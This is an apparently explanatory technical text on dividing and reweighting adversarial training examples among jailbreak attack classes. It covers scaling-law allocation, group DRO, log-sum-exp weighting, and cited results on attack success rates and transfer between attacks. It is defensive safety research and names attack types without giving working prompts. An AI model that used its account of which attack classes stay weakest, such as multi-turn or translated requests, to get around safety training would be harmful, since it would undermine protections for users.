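The term $d_k n_k^{-\beta}$ is the part of the loss that only the class's own examples can reduce. The constant $d_k$ measures how difficult the class is, and the exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly examples help. Halving this part takes four times as many examples when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 1,024 times as many when $\beta$ is 0.1. The term $t_k n^{-\gamma}$ falls as the total number of examples across all classes grows, so it represents transfer between classes in a simple way. The floor $f_k$ is the loss that remains however many examples the team adds.

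Rolf and colleagues derive this shape for a linear regression in which two groups share slopes but have different intercepts. Every example helps estimate the slopes, but only a group's own examples help estimate its intercept. The error on a group therefore has one part that shrinks as $n_k$ grows and another that shrinks as $n$ grows. For attacks, the shared part might be learning to refuse harmful requests in general, and the part specific to a class might be learning to recognize harmful requests disguised in a particular way.

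The formula is unreliable when a class has very few examples. It predicts an infinite loss at $n_k = 0$, but a chat model with ordinary safety training resists many attacks without training on any adversarial examples. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula only to groups above a minimum size, which ranged from 50 to 2,500 examples depending on the dataset.

### The lowest average loss

When the total $n$ is fixed, the transfer term and the floor are the same for every allocation. Minimizing the average loss then means minimizing $\sum_k p_k d_k n_k^{-\beta}$, where $p_k$ is again the share of attacks that belong to class $k$. One more example of class $k$ lowers this sum by about

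$$\beta\, p_k d_k\, n_k^{-(\beta+1)}$$

If that figure is higher for one class than for another, the team can lower the average by moving an example from the second class to the first. At the best allocation it is equal for all classes, which gives

$$\frac{n_k}{n} = \frac{(p_k d_k)^{1/(\beta+1)}}{\sum_j (p_j d_j)^{1/(\beta+1)}}$$

Suppose a team has 10,000 examples to divide between two attack classes, with $\beta = 0.5$, no transfer and no floors. Class A makes up 90% of attacks and has a difficulty constant of 1. Class B makes up 10% and has a difficulty constant of 4.

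| Allocation | Share for A | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to frequency | 90% | 0.011 | 0.126 | 0.022 |
| Lowest average | 63% | 0.013 | 0.066 | 0.018 |
| Even split | 50% | 0.014 | 0.057 | 0.018 |
| Lowest average if one attacker in six switches to B | 45% | 0.015 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| Lowest worst-class loss | 6% | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

Copying the frequencies of real attacks into the training set is a poor choice even for a team that cares only about the average loss. At that allocation, one more example of B lowers the average loss 12 times as much as one more example of A. This is partly because B is harder, and partly because B is rare, so it has had few examples and is still on the steep part of its curve. Even with equal constants, the formula gives B about 19% of the examples, nearly twice its share of attacks. Rolf and colleagues prove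 more generally that when all groups are equally difficult, any group that makes up no more than $1/K$ of the population, where $K$ is the number of groups, should get at least its population share.

The average loss stays within 3% of its minimum when A gets anywhere from 50% to 75% of the examples, but the loss on B varies from 0.057 to 0.080 over that range. A team can therefore improve protection against B considerably with almost no increase in average loss. If the losses are interpreted as attack success rates, the even split gives fewer harmful responses than the average-optimal allocation once about one attacker in twenty switches to B.

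A team that expects some attackers to switch classes can adjust the attack frequencies to account for it. If one attacker in six moves to B, B's frequency rises to 25%, and the same formula reduces A's share of the examples to 45%. This shortcut works as long as B remains the weaker class.

When the budget is compute and one example of class $k$ takes $m_k$ units of compute, the best number of examples is proportional to $(p_k d_k/m_k)^{1/(\beta+1)}$. R2D2's suffixes take 128.5 times as many passes as continuous attacks. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and everything else is equal, they should get about one twenty-fifth as many examples, which would still take five times as much compute in total.

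### Equal losses

The worst-class objective instead requires equal losses across classes, because whenever one class has a higher loss than the others, the team can lower the maximum by moving examples to it. Without transfer or floors, this makes $n_k$ proportional to $d_k^{1/\beta}$. B's constant is four times A's, so B needs $4^2 = 16$ times as many examples. Neither frequency nor price affects this ratio.

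The worst-class allocation more than triples class A's loss compared with the average-optimal allocation, from 0.013 to 0.041, and more than doubles the average loss. If we again read the losses as success rates, the worst-class allocation gives fewer harmful responses than the average-optimal one only if nearly half of the attackers switch to B.

Equal losses aren't always possible. If earlier safety training had already brought the loss on A down to 0.03 with no adversarial examples, the worst-class rule would give B the whole budget, and B's loss would still be higher, at 0.04.

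Equalizing the losses requires a much more extreme split when the loss on one class has a floor. Suppose the loss on B can never fall below 0.05. The allocation that minimizes average loss still gives A 63% of the examples, with losses of 0.013 on A and 0.116 on B. Equalizing the losses means giving B about 99% of the examples, which leaves A with roughly 120. The loss on B then falls only to 0.090, while the loss on A rises to 0.090. The average loss is about four times what it was under the first allocation.

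The regret form of the objective subtracts the floor, which restores the split of 6% and 94%. The loss is then 0.091 on B and 0.041 on A. Compared with this split, the plain worst-class rule lowers the loss on B by another 0.001 but more than doubles the loss on A. A team whose weakest class receives most of the budget should check whether that class is still improving.

### New examples or heavier weights

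The team could multiply the loss on each existing example of B instead of collecting more examples. Both methods can make B count for half of the training loss, but they differ in how precisely the training set measures that loss.

Let $q_k$ be the share of the total loss that class $k$ should have, and $V_k$ the variance of the loss between examples within the class. Each example gets the weight $q_k n/n_k$, so the weighted average has the right expected value under any allocation. For a fixed model, its variance is

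$$\sum_k \frac{q_k^2 V_k}{n_k}$$

Suppose attack classes A and B should count equally and have the same variance. Compared with 5,000 examples of each, a split of 9,000 and 1,000 has 2.8 times the variance, and a split of 9,900 and 100 has 25 times. With the 9,900 and 100 split, half of the training loss depends on 100 examples, each with a weight of 50, so the quirks of a few jailbreaks can have a large effect on what the model learns.

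The variance is lowest when $n_k$ is proportional to $q_k\sqrt{V_k}$, which makes the weights proportional to $1/\sqrt{V_k}$. If losses on B have three times the standard deviation of losses on A, the best set has 2,500 examples of A and 7,500 of B, and each B example has a third of the weight of an A example. Its variance is 20% lower than that of an even split. Survey statisticians have worked with rules of this kind since at least 1934, when Jerzy Neyman wrote about dividing a sample between parts of a population.

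Rolf and colleagues conclude that weights and allocations are complementary. The objective determines how much each class should count, most of that emphasis should come from the number of examples allocated to the class, and weights can correct for differences in variance. When a class has a weight above the ideal, it is better to collect more examples of it and weight it less. Their proof concerns how well a sample measures a given model's loss, so it doesn't by itself show how well a trained model will do on new attacks.

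Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Rapid Response*. They trained a classifier that screens prompts before they reach a chat model, using one successful jailbreak from each of several attack strategies and up to 1,000 variants per strategy written by another language model. When they used fewer variants, they repeated the available examples to keep the training set the same size. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time with repetition alone and about 1.3% of the time with the full set of variants. Repeating an example has much the same effect as giving it a higher weight, so the whole improvement came from new text. One jailbreak per strategy is a very small starting set, though, and a team that already had 500 varied examples would presumably gain less from adding variants.

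### Five datasets without attacks

Rolf and colleagues tested how much allocation matters on five datasets, each with two groups. They kept the training set at a fixed size and varied its composition from entirely one group to entirely the other, with ten random repetitions. They then trained on sets of other sizes and fitted the loss curves with a separate exponent for each group.

| Dataset | Groups | Fixed training size | Fitted exponents $\beta$ |
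|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 (photographs) | Animals, vehicles | 10,000 | 0.47, 0.54 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | Patients 55 and over, under 55 | 4,092 | 0.20, 0.13 |
| Goodreads (book reviews) | History, fantasy | 50,000 | 0.07, 0.02 |
| Mooc (online students) | At most secondary education, more | 3,897 | 0.14, 0.07 |
| Adult (incomes) | Women, men | 10,771 | 0.02, 0.21 |

Loss over the whole population barely changed across the middle range of allocations, but the losses of individual groups often changed considerably, as in the worked example. In the photograph dataset, population loss rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. In the skin lesion image dataset, it rose when older patients made up less than 20%.

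Reweighting and group DRO helped most when one group was almost absent from the training set and helped less near the best allocation. Rolf and colleagues suggest that these methods are useful partly because they make up for a bad allocation. Reweighting had little effect on the student and income data, where the models were random forests, and made predictions worse on the book reviews.

The exponents show that the usefulness of a group's own examples can vary greatly. For the photographs, the exponents are near 0.5, as in the worked example, and including the total number of examples barely improved the fit. For the book reviews, halving the part of the loss specific to history would take more than 11,000 times as many history reviews, and the total number of reviews mattered more.

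The formula for the lowest average assumes that all classes share one exponent, so it is also unreliable when exponents differ within a dataset. The team then has to equalize the gain from one more example across classes numerically. The result depends on the size of the budget, so an allocation that works for 1,000 examples may be wrong for 100,000. As the budget grows, the best allocation shifts towards classes with small exponents, because their losses are still falling slowly after the others have levelled off.

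### Estimating the curves from a pilot

A team can estimate the constants before the main training run from a small pilot set. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with the book reviews. They drew a pilot set of 2,500 reviews per genre, trained models on many subsets of different sizes and mixes, and fitted a curve for each genre. They used the curves to calculate which allocation should minimize the worst-group loss in a new training set of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews. They then drew that set, trained on it, and repeated the procedure ten times.

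On average, the estimated allocation had a lower worst-group loss than an even split or one that followed population shares, and it did not increase the population loss. The estimates varied widely between trials. For 5,000 new reviews, the suggested share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4%. For 40,000, eight times the size of the pilot, it ranged from 0.002% to 82%, when the best share in hindsight was 7%. Rolf and colleagues advise treating such an estimate as one of many signals, particularly when the new set is much larger than the pilot.

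The worst-class rule itself is probably part of the cause. Without floors or transfer, the ratio of examples between two classes is the ratio of their constants raised to the power $1/\beta$. When $\beta$ is 0.05, which is typical of the book reviews, the power is 20, so a 10% error in the ratio of the constants changes the allocation ratio almost sevenfold. The average-optimal rule uses the power $1/(\beta+1)$, which is always below 1, so an error in the ratio of the constants causes a smaller relative error in the allocation ratio.

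Measurements of attack success are noisy enough for this to matter. Suppose the ASR for a class falls from 20% after 500 training examples to 10% after 2,000, measured on 150 separate test prompts each time. The best estimate of $\beta$ is 0.5, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.92. If the constants stay at 1 and 4, the average-optimal share for class A varies only between 60% and 68% over that interval, while the worst-class share varies between 18% and nearly zero. A team with a pilot of this size can use the average-optimal rule, perhaps with frequencies that allow for some switching, but it shouldn't trust a worst-class allocation calculated in one step. It can instead shift the budget gradually and measure again after each batch.

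A full pilot may take too much compute. Rolf and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs per trial, which is practical with the simple classifier they used for the reviews but takes far more compute with a language model. A cruder method is to assume that $\beta$ is 0.5, ignore floors and transfer, and estimate each constant from the last training run as $d_k = L_k \sqrt{n_k}$. Suppose paraphrases succeed 4% of the time after 2,000 training examples, and multi-turn conversations succeed 12% of the time after 500. The constants are then 1.8 and 2.7, so multi-turn conversations are only 1.5 times as difficult, even though their success rate is three times as high, because the model has had a quarter as many examples of them. Dividing the budget in proportion to success rates would overstate the difficulty of attack classes that had few examples in the last run.

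### Classes that do not respond

All of this assumes that more examples of a class reduce its loss. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found that this doesn't hold for many groups. They used datasets of coloured digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments, and divided each one in several ways, for example by sex, age or type of scanner. For each division, they fine-tuned models on training sets of a fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

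When whole models were fine-tuned, the effect of a group's share of the training examples varied greatly. Raising that share from 0% to 100% increased accuracy on the group by about 13 percentage points when the groups were sources of skin images, averaged over both groups, and by 0.4 points when they were male and female chest X-ray patients. The comments are the closest of the four to language-model safety, because the task was to detect toxic ones. The gain there was about 9 points when the comments were divided by whether they mentioned sexual orientation, 2 points when they were divided by whether they mentioned gender, and 1 point when they were divided at random.

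Alloula and colleagues also tried to fit the curves of Rolf and colleagues, but the results were unstable. For one sex in the X-ray data, they estimated the square root of the difficulty constant at 278, with a standard deviation of 647. They suspect that the method fails when a group shows no improvement, because there is no curve to fit, so they used straight lines instead. However, straight lines hide diminishing returns. The average slope over the first and last tenth of the range was about twice the slope over the whole range, so the first few examples from a missing group helped more than the same number added later.

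The two studies conflict less than this suggests. The formula allows a group that doesn't respond to extra examples to have a difficulty constant of zero, and the average-optimal rule then gives that group no examples. These classes are hard to identify in practice, because neither a group's initial accuracy nor its scarcity in the earlier training data reliably predicted its response. Initial accuracy was strongly correlated with the response in the toxic comments, moderately in the X-rays and hardly at all in the skin lesions.

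A better predictor was how differently the model represents the two groups internally. Alloula and colleagues took the numbers that a model computes just before its final layer and compared their distributions for examples with the same correct label. Their measure was total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They prove that if the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for each label, and two models use the same internal representation, then

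$$|\Delta \text{Acc}_{\text{group}}| \le 2\varepsilon + |\Delta \text{Acc}_{\text{overall}}|$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy between the two models. If a model represents two groups almost identically, changing the allocation between them can't move either group's accuracy far from the overall figure.

The guarantee is loose in practice. In the digit experiment, the distance between low and high digits was 0.17, so the bound allows a difference of 34 points. Even red and green digits, which the model treated alike, had about half that distance, partly because estimates from small samples tend to be too high. The correlation is more useful because, across the real datasets, groups that were further apart usually responded more to their allocation, including when the researchers fine-tuned whole models or trained them from scratch. When they added a training penalty that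 reduced the distance by about 13%, the response to allocation also shrank.

This suggests that before buying examples, a team could cheaply compare the model's internal representations of harmful requests in two disguises, such as role-play and hypothetical framing. If the representations nearly coincide, the team might treat the two disguises as one attack class and spend the money elsewhere. These experiments covered classifiers with two groups at a time, so they don't establish that the same distances predict how a chat model will respond to jailbreak training.

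### Transfer between particular classes

The transfer term in the formula counts examples from all other classes as equally useful, so it drops out of the average-optimal allocation. In practice, examples of some classes can transfer better than others, and a class that helps others should get more examples than its own loss would justify. Suppose each example of B reduces the loss on A as much as 0.3 of an example of A would, while examples of A don't reduce the loss on B. The loss on A becomes $(n_A + 0.3\,n_B)^{-0.5}$, and the average-optimal share for A falls from 63% to 51%.

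Transfer between attacks on language models seems to depend on direction. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers built from language models of many sizes against one kind of added text and tested them against others. Training on a strong search for adversarial suffixes also protected models of every size against a weaker search that used random strings. Training on random strings gave much less protection against the strong search, whose success rate on small models fell only from more than 95% to almost 75%. Larger models gained even less. Training against strings at the end of a prompt also didn't reliably protect models when the same search placed its string at the beginning.

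Transfer can also be negative. In the skin images that Rolf and colleagues used, one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Removing those images improved the score for detecting malignant lesions in the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The formula can't produce this result, because its transfer term always falls as the training set grows.

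Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a chat model in *CHASE*. They trained one language model to rewrite harmful requests until they worked, and then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse the rewrites. They tested it on two sets of harmful requests, using five kinds of attack that it hadn't trained on. They scored harmful responses from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing they were, and counted refusals as 0. The score fell by 43.2% on average, but by only 20% to 28% for an attack that revises its prompt after each refusal. On one of the test sets, the score for translated requests rose from 0.040 to 0.115.

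Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute the rise to a slight weakening of the model's safety in other languages, and they consider the remaining harm negligible at that score. But a team that used its whole budget on rewrites would have made its model weaker against translations, so it would need some translated examples just to maintain the model's original resistance to them. To include such effects in an allocation, the team would have to estimate a separate transfer constant for every ordered pair of classes, which makes the estimation problem worse because five classes have 20 such pairs.

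### Curves for attacks on language models

There is little evidence on how quickly additional training examples reduce the success rate of each kind of attack on a language model. The ideal experiment would train the same chat model on different numbers of paraphrases, suffixes and multi-turn conversations, and plot attack success against the number of examples for each. The closest results are for classifiers.

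Howe and colleagues generated 200 new attacked examples in each round of training and mixed them with earlier ones and with ordinary data. On several tasks, the success rate of the suffix search fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds (about 1,000 new attacked examples). Further rounds took it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed more compute than smaller ones but fewer rounds, so anyone who runs a pilot on a small model will probably overestimate how many examples a large one needs.

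The curves of Rolf and colleagues also assume that every example of a class comes from the same fixed distribution. If a team generates new attacks in each round, the thousandth suffix targets a more robust model than the first did, so training on it may help more or less than training on the first. A team that fits a curve to attacks generated in advance shouldn't expect it to hold for attacks generated during training.

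The prompt-screening classifier of Peng and colleagues improved most with its first examples. One observed jailbreak per strategy, expanded into about 1,000 variants, cut the success of further attacks using the same strategies by 99.6% on average. The reduction was 93.6% for modified versions of those strategies, such as those with a different encoding or an added layer of disguise. More observed jailbreaks generally brought further improvement. A chat model may not learn as quickly, because it has to keep answering harmless requests that resemble attacks in form, while a screening classifier only has to recognize that form. If it did, a team would do better to collect a few examples from each of many classes than thousands from a few classes.

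## How reweighting shifts training towards the classes that fail

A team can still reweight its examples after collecting them. Suppose a dataset has the same proportions as the traffic of the chatbot in the earlier example, with 4,500 paraphrases, 4,500 role-play prompts and 1,000 multi-turn conversations. Unless the team changes the weights, multi-turn conversations get a tenth of the total weight, even if they succeed far more often than the other attacks.

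### Fixed weights

The simplest method fixes the weights before training. As before, if class $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ examples and should have a share $q_k$ of the total loss, each of its examples gets the weight $q_k n/n_k$. These are importance weights, the ratio of a class's intended share to its actual share of the examples. Equal shares for the three classes give a weight of 0.74 to each paraphrase and role-play prompt and 3.33 to each multi-turn conversation. A team that expects one attacker in six to switch to multi-turn conversations would aim for a 25% share for that class, which gives each conversation a weight of 2.5.

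Sampling can have the same effect as weights. The training code picks a class with probability $q_k$, then picks a random example from that class. Sagawa and colleagues balanced their groups this way because an earlier comparison had found it more effective than similar methods. The average update is the same as with weights, but individual batches differ. A batch of 32 drawn from the whole dataset contains about three multi-turn conversations, and one batch in 29 contains none, so a weight of 3.33 makes the updates noisy. Balanced sampling puts about 11 conversations in each batch. The drawback is that conversations repeat more often. Over 10,000 draws, each conversation is picked 3.3 times on average, compared with only 0.74 times for each paraphrase.

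Giving each class an equal share of training corrects for its size but not for its difficulty. Sagawa and colleagues compared balanced sampling with group DRO on recognizing blond hair in celebrity photographs, with groups defined by hair colour and sex. Accuracy on the worst group was 47.8% with ordinary training, 83.3% with balanced sampling and 88.9% with group DRO. On a second task, which used pairs of sentences that might contradict each other, the corresponding figures were 66.4%, 64.8% and 77.7%. Balanced sampling therefore greatly improved worst-group accuracy on the first task but didn't improve it on the second.

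### Weights that follow the losses

Group DRO adjusts the class weights during training. It starts with equal weights $q_k$ and repeats four steps:

1. Measure the mean loss $L_k$ of each class under the current model.
2. Multiply each class weight by $e^{\eta L_k}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model with a gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_k q_k L_k$.

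Here are two rounds with a step size of 0.5. The losses are invented and change much faster than they would in a real run.

| | Paraphrases | Role-play | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Loss in round 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Multiplier | 1.11 | 1.28 | 2.72 |
| Weight after round 1 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Loss in round 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Multiplier | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.82 |
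| Weight after round 2 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

The multi-turn class's loss fell from 2.0 to 1.2 between the rounds, but its weight still rose because its loss remained the highest. After any number of rounds, a class's weight is proportional to $e^{\eta S_k}$, where $S_k$ is the sum of its losses so far.

Because each class's weight depends on the sum of its past losses, the weights can react slowly. Suppose that from the third round on, the multi-turn loss stays at 0.4 and the role-play loss at 0.6. The model now does worse on role-play, but the multi-turn total is 3.2 against 1.1 for role-play, and the gap closes by only 0.2 per round, so role-play needs 11 rounds to overtake. Changing the step size wouldn't shorten this, since it scales both totals equally.

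The lag matters if the worst class changes often. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, tracked the worst data source, such as mathematics or code, while they fine-tuned language models in three ways. The worst source changed 20 to 41 times per 1,000 steps on average, depending on the type of training. Their alternative keeps a moving average of each source's loss that gives older measurements less weight, adds a bonus that grows while a source goes unsampled, and trains on the source with the highest total. In four settings, accuracy on the weakest source was 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points higher than with samplers based on exponential weights, though those samplers were simplified adaptations of published methods. None of the data consisted of attacks, so how often the worst attack class changes is still unknown.

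Measuring every class at every step would take a lot of compute. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm therefore draws one example from a randomly chosen group, updates only that group's weight, and scales the model's gradient by the new weight. This added less than 5% to the running time.

The loss in step 2 has to be a mean, not a sum. In round 2 above, a batch of 100 examples drawn in the dataset's proportions would have summed losses of 13.5 for paraphrases, 27 for role-play and 12 for multi-turn conversations. An algorithm that used these sums would give multi-turn conversations the least weight, even though they have the highest loss per example. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* by tracking a moving average of each group's mean loss.

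A team could also drop the weights and always train on whichever class currently has the highest loss. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) propose this method in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, using a fixed comparison set to measure the losses. It is easy to implement, but exponential weights change more smoothly, and Sagawa and colleagues found that an older algorithm that also picked the worst group at every step was sometimes unstable.

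If one class stays much harder than the rest, either method will eventually train on almost nothing else. Abernethy and colleagues suggest replacing each class with a blend of that class and the whole population. If the class makes up a share $s$ of the blend, the algorithm minimizes $(1-s)$ times the average loss plus $s$ times the worst-class loss, which is the partial-switching objective from earlier. With $s = 1/6$, multi-turn conversations get at most 25% of the weight. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead minimizes the average loss of the $k$ worst classes, so no class gets more than $1/k$ of the weight.

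### What the guarantee covers

Sagawa and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches the lowest possible worst-class loss. With $K$ classes and $T$ steps, the expected remaining excess is at most

$$2K\sqrt{\frac{10\left(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log K\right)}{T}}$$

where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the model's parameters, the gradients and the losses. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The number of classes matters even more, since the steps needed for a given accuracy grow with $K^2 \log K$. Going from 5 classes to 50 multiplies them by about 240. Zhang, Bai and colleagues improve this to $K \log K$, or a factor of 24, with a similar algorithm and a different analysis. No method can do better than growth in proportion to $K$, so splitting attacks into hundreds of classes is expensive even in theory.

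The guarantee applies to the average of all the models from the training run, whereas teams normally release the last one. It also requires a convex loss, meaning the loss of a model halfway between two others is never higher than the average of their losses. Linear classifiers can meet this condition, but neural networks don't. Results for non-convex losses remain narrow. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026), for instance, proves a guarantee for a single neuron.

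Sagawa and colleagues show that when the loss is convex, the worst-class solution, like the regret solution, also minimizes a weighted average of the class losses for some fixed set of weights. At that solution, no change in the weights can raise the weighted loss, and no change in the model can lower it. A team that knew those weights could train with them from the start instead of using group DRO.

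For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points where the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1. A simplified version needs only three models:

| Model | Loss on class A | Loss on class B | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

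Under any weights, model 3 has a weighted average loss of 0.6, but at least one of models 1 and 2 has 0.5 or less, so minimizing a weighted average never selects model 3. With a convex loss this couldn't happen, because a model halfway between models 1 and 2 would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each class and would beat model 3.

This possibility may not matter much in practice. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove that even for non-convex losses, any local minimum of the worst-class objective is a point where the gradient of some weighted average of the class losses is zero. That point may be a local maximum of the average, in which case training on fixed weights won't find it, but the usual group DRO algorithms won't either, because they also work by reducing a weighted average. Słowik and Bottou conclude that running such an algorithm is not substantially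 different from training on well-chosen weights. On this view, group DRO is mainly a way to find good weights without training a separate model for every candidate set.

### Reweighting single examples

Reweighting can also work without class labels, by giving each example a weight that depends on its own loss. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues do this for language models with the KL-divergence ball described earlier. For single examples with equal starting weights, the logarithmic term of that objective becomes the log-sum-exp loss, $\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\right)$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature. It equals the highest weighted loss that an adversary could reach if moving away from equal weights cost $\tau$ per unit of KL divergence. The adversary's best choice of weights is

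$$q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

The gradient of the log-sum-exp loss is $\sum_i q_i \nabla \ell_i$, so a model trained on this loss gets the weighted updates automatically, with no separate step for the weights. For three examples with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, the results are:

| Temperature | Weights | Log-sum-exp loss | KL divergence from equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
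| Very high | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.90 (the average) | 0 |
| 5 | 0.29, 0.30, 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.12, 0.16, 0.72 | 1.23 | 0.315 |
| Near 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 (the maximum) | 1.10 |

Log-sum-exp weighting is closely related to group DRO. One round of group DRO with step size $\eta$, starting from equal weights, gives the same weights as log-sum-exp with temperature $1/\eta$. The main difference is that group DRO's weights also depend on past losses, while log-sum-exp weights depend only on current ones. Log-sum-exp weights therefore adjust immediately when a different example becomes the hardest, but they are also noisier.

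The last column of the table shows how the radius of the ball sets the temperature. The worst weights in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ lie on its edge, so the temperature must make the divergence exactly $\varepsilon$. For these losses, a radius of 0.315 gives a temperature of 1, and a radius of 0.1 gives about 1.8. When the radius is at least $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, the ball contains every possible set of weights, and all the weight goes to the hardest example.

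Zhang, Birrell and colleagues search for this temperature separately in each batch. Lowering the temperature always raises the divergence or leaves it unchanged, so they can bracket the right value and keep halving the interval. The search needs their stabilizing term because the formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero.

With a fixed temperature, reweighting weakens as the losses fall. Suppose training reduces the three losses tenfold, to 0.02, 0.05 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the weights become 0.31, 0.32 and 0.37, which are almost equal. If the radius is fixed instead, the temperature also falls tenfold and the weights don't change. Training therefore continues to emphasize hard examples in its later stages, but it also gives extra weight to the highest losses when the differences between them are only noise.

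A radius is easier to choose when expressed as a number of examples. *RAD-TFM* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, shows that when all $n$ examples start with equal weights, limiting the KL divergence to $\varepsilon$ is the same as keeping the entropy of the weights above $\log n - \varepsilon$. Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread, and its exponential can serve as an effective number of examples. This number is at least about 90% of the batch size for a radius of 0.1, and at least about 61% for a radius of 0.5.

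Batch size also matters when weights are calculated within each batch, which *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) describes as the straightforward approach. An example then gets a high weight for being harder than the others in its batch, even if it is easy by the standards of the whole dataset. With one example per batch, there is nothing to compare it with, and the method becomes ordinary average training. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) derives the same exponential weights as probabilities for sampling examples. Sampling from the whole dataset would stop an example's weight from depending on which others are in its batch, but it requires a recorded loss for every example, and those records go out of date as the model changes.

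### A hard example or a hard class

Weighting individual examples by their loss can favour a different class than weighting whole classes by their mean loss. Suppose class A has two examples with losses of 0.1 and 1.9, and class B has two with losses of 1.2 each. The mean losses are 1.0 and 1.2, so exponential class weights at a temperature of 1 give 45% to A and 55% to B. Weighting the four examples separately at the same temperature gives 54% to A and 46% to B. The example with a loss of 1.9 gets about 46% by itself, as much as the whole of class B.

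Upweighting a single high-loss example is useful if the example is a new trick that the team filed under an old class, but harmful if the example has a wrong label. Group DRO averages the loss over each class, which dilutes the effect of both kinds of example. This makes it less sensitive to single errors, but it can overlook a rare trick in an otherwise easy class.

When training models on mathematics problems, Panaganti and colleagues grouped the problems by current difficulty, measured by how often recent attempts had succeeded, and applied exponential weights to the groups. A problem changed group only when its success rate crossed a boundary by a margin, so that noise didn't keep moving it back and forth. The share of problems solved within eight attempts rose by about 10.6% relative to the baseline, averaged over three model sizes. For attacks, a team could group harmful requests by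 how often they currently get a harmful answer. Unlike checking a mathematics answer, though, deciding whether a response is harmful requires a judge, whose errors would put some requests in the wrong group.

### Making up for small classes

All of these methods use losses on the training examples, but the aim is to reduce the loss on new attacks. The difference between the two, the generalization gap, tends to be larger for small classes. Sagawa and colleagues found this with photographs of birds against land or water backgrounds, where the smallest group had 56 of the 4,795 training examples. One group DRO model was 15.4 percentage points less accurate on new images than on training images for that group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. An algorithm that uses only training losses will therefore underestimate the small group's loss on new examples.

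Their correction adds an estimate of the gap to each loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_k \left\{L_k(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_k}}\right\}$$

The square root comes from standard theoretical bounds on the generalization gap, which shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size. The team has to tune the constant $C$, which depends on how easily the model overfits. With $C = 2$, the correction adds 0.03 for a class of 4,500 examples, 0.06 for one of 1,000 and 0.28 for one of 50. Group DRO pushes the corrected losses towards equality, so the class of 50 would need a training loss 0.25 lower than the class of 4,500 for the two to count as equally hard. Like the floors in the regret objective, the correction would have no effect on training that minimizes the average loss.

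On the bird photographs, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On the celebrity photographs, where the gaps varied less, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. A constant of 2 balanced the bird groups best, while 4 overcompensated, improving small groups at the expense of large ones. In both experiments, a strong penalty on the size of the model's parameters also kept the model from fitting every training example.

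With generated attacks, $n_k$ can be misleading. A class made of 1,000 rewrites of one jailbreak gets the same correction as a class of 1,000 unrelated jailbreaks, although a model trained on the rewrites would probably be less robust to a new attack of that type. Counting distinct original attacks instead may give a better estimate of the gap.

The correction adds a constant to each loss, whereas the regret objective subtracts one. Słowik and Bottou treat such constants as calibration: the team uses them to set which differences between groups it accepts. If a hard class is both small and close to its floor, the correction raises its weight and the regret objective lowers it. Held-out examples are then the best way to find out whether more weight would still improve the class on new attacks.

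### Labels, validation data and tuning

The methods differ mainly in what a team has to know before it starts:

| Method | Needs class labels | What the team chooses | What gets more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Yes | The target mix | Classes chosen in advance |
| Group DRO | Yes | Step size | Classes with a high mean loss |
| Group DRO with size correction | Yes | Step size and $C$ | Classes with a high mean loss or few examples |
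| Groups by current difficulty | No | Group boundaries and step size | Groups with a high mean loss |
| Log-sum-exp | No | Radius or temperature | Examples with a high loss |

A team that generates its own attacks knows how it made each one, so it can label them by class, whereas getting labels is often the main obstacle in other fields. Labels are more likely to be missing for attacks taken from real traffic, or for a dimension nobody recorded, such as language.

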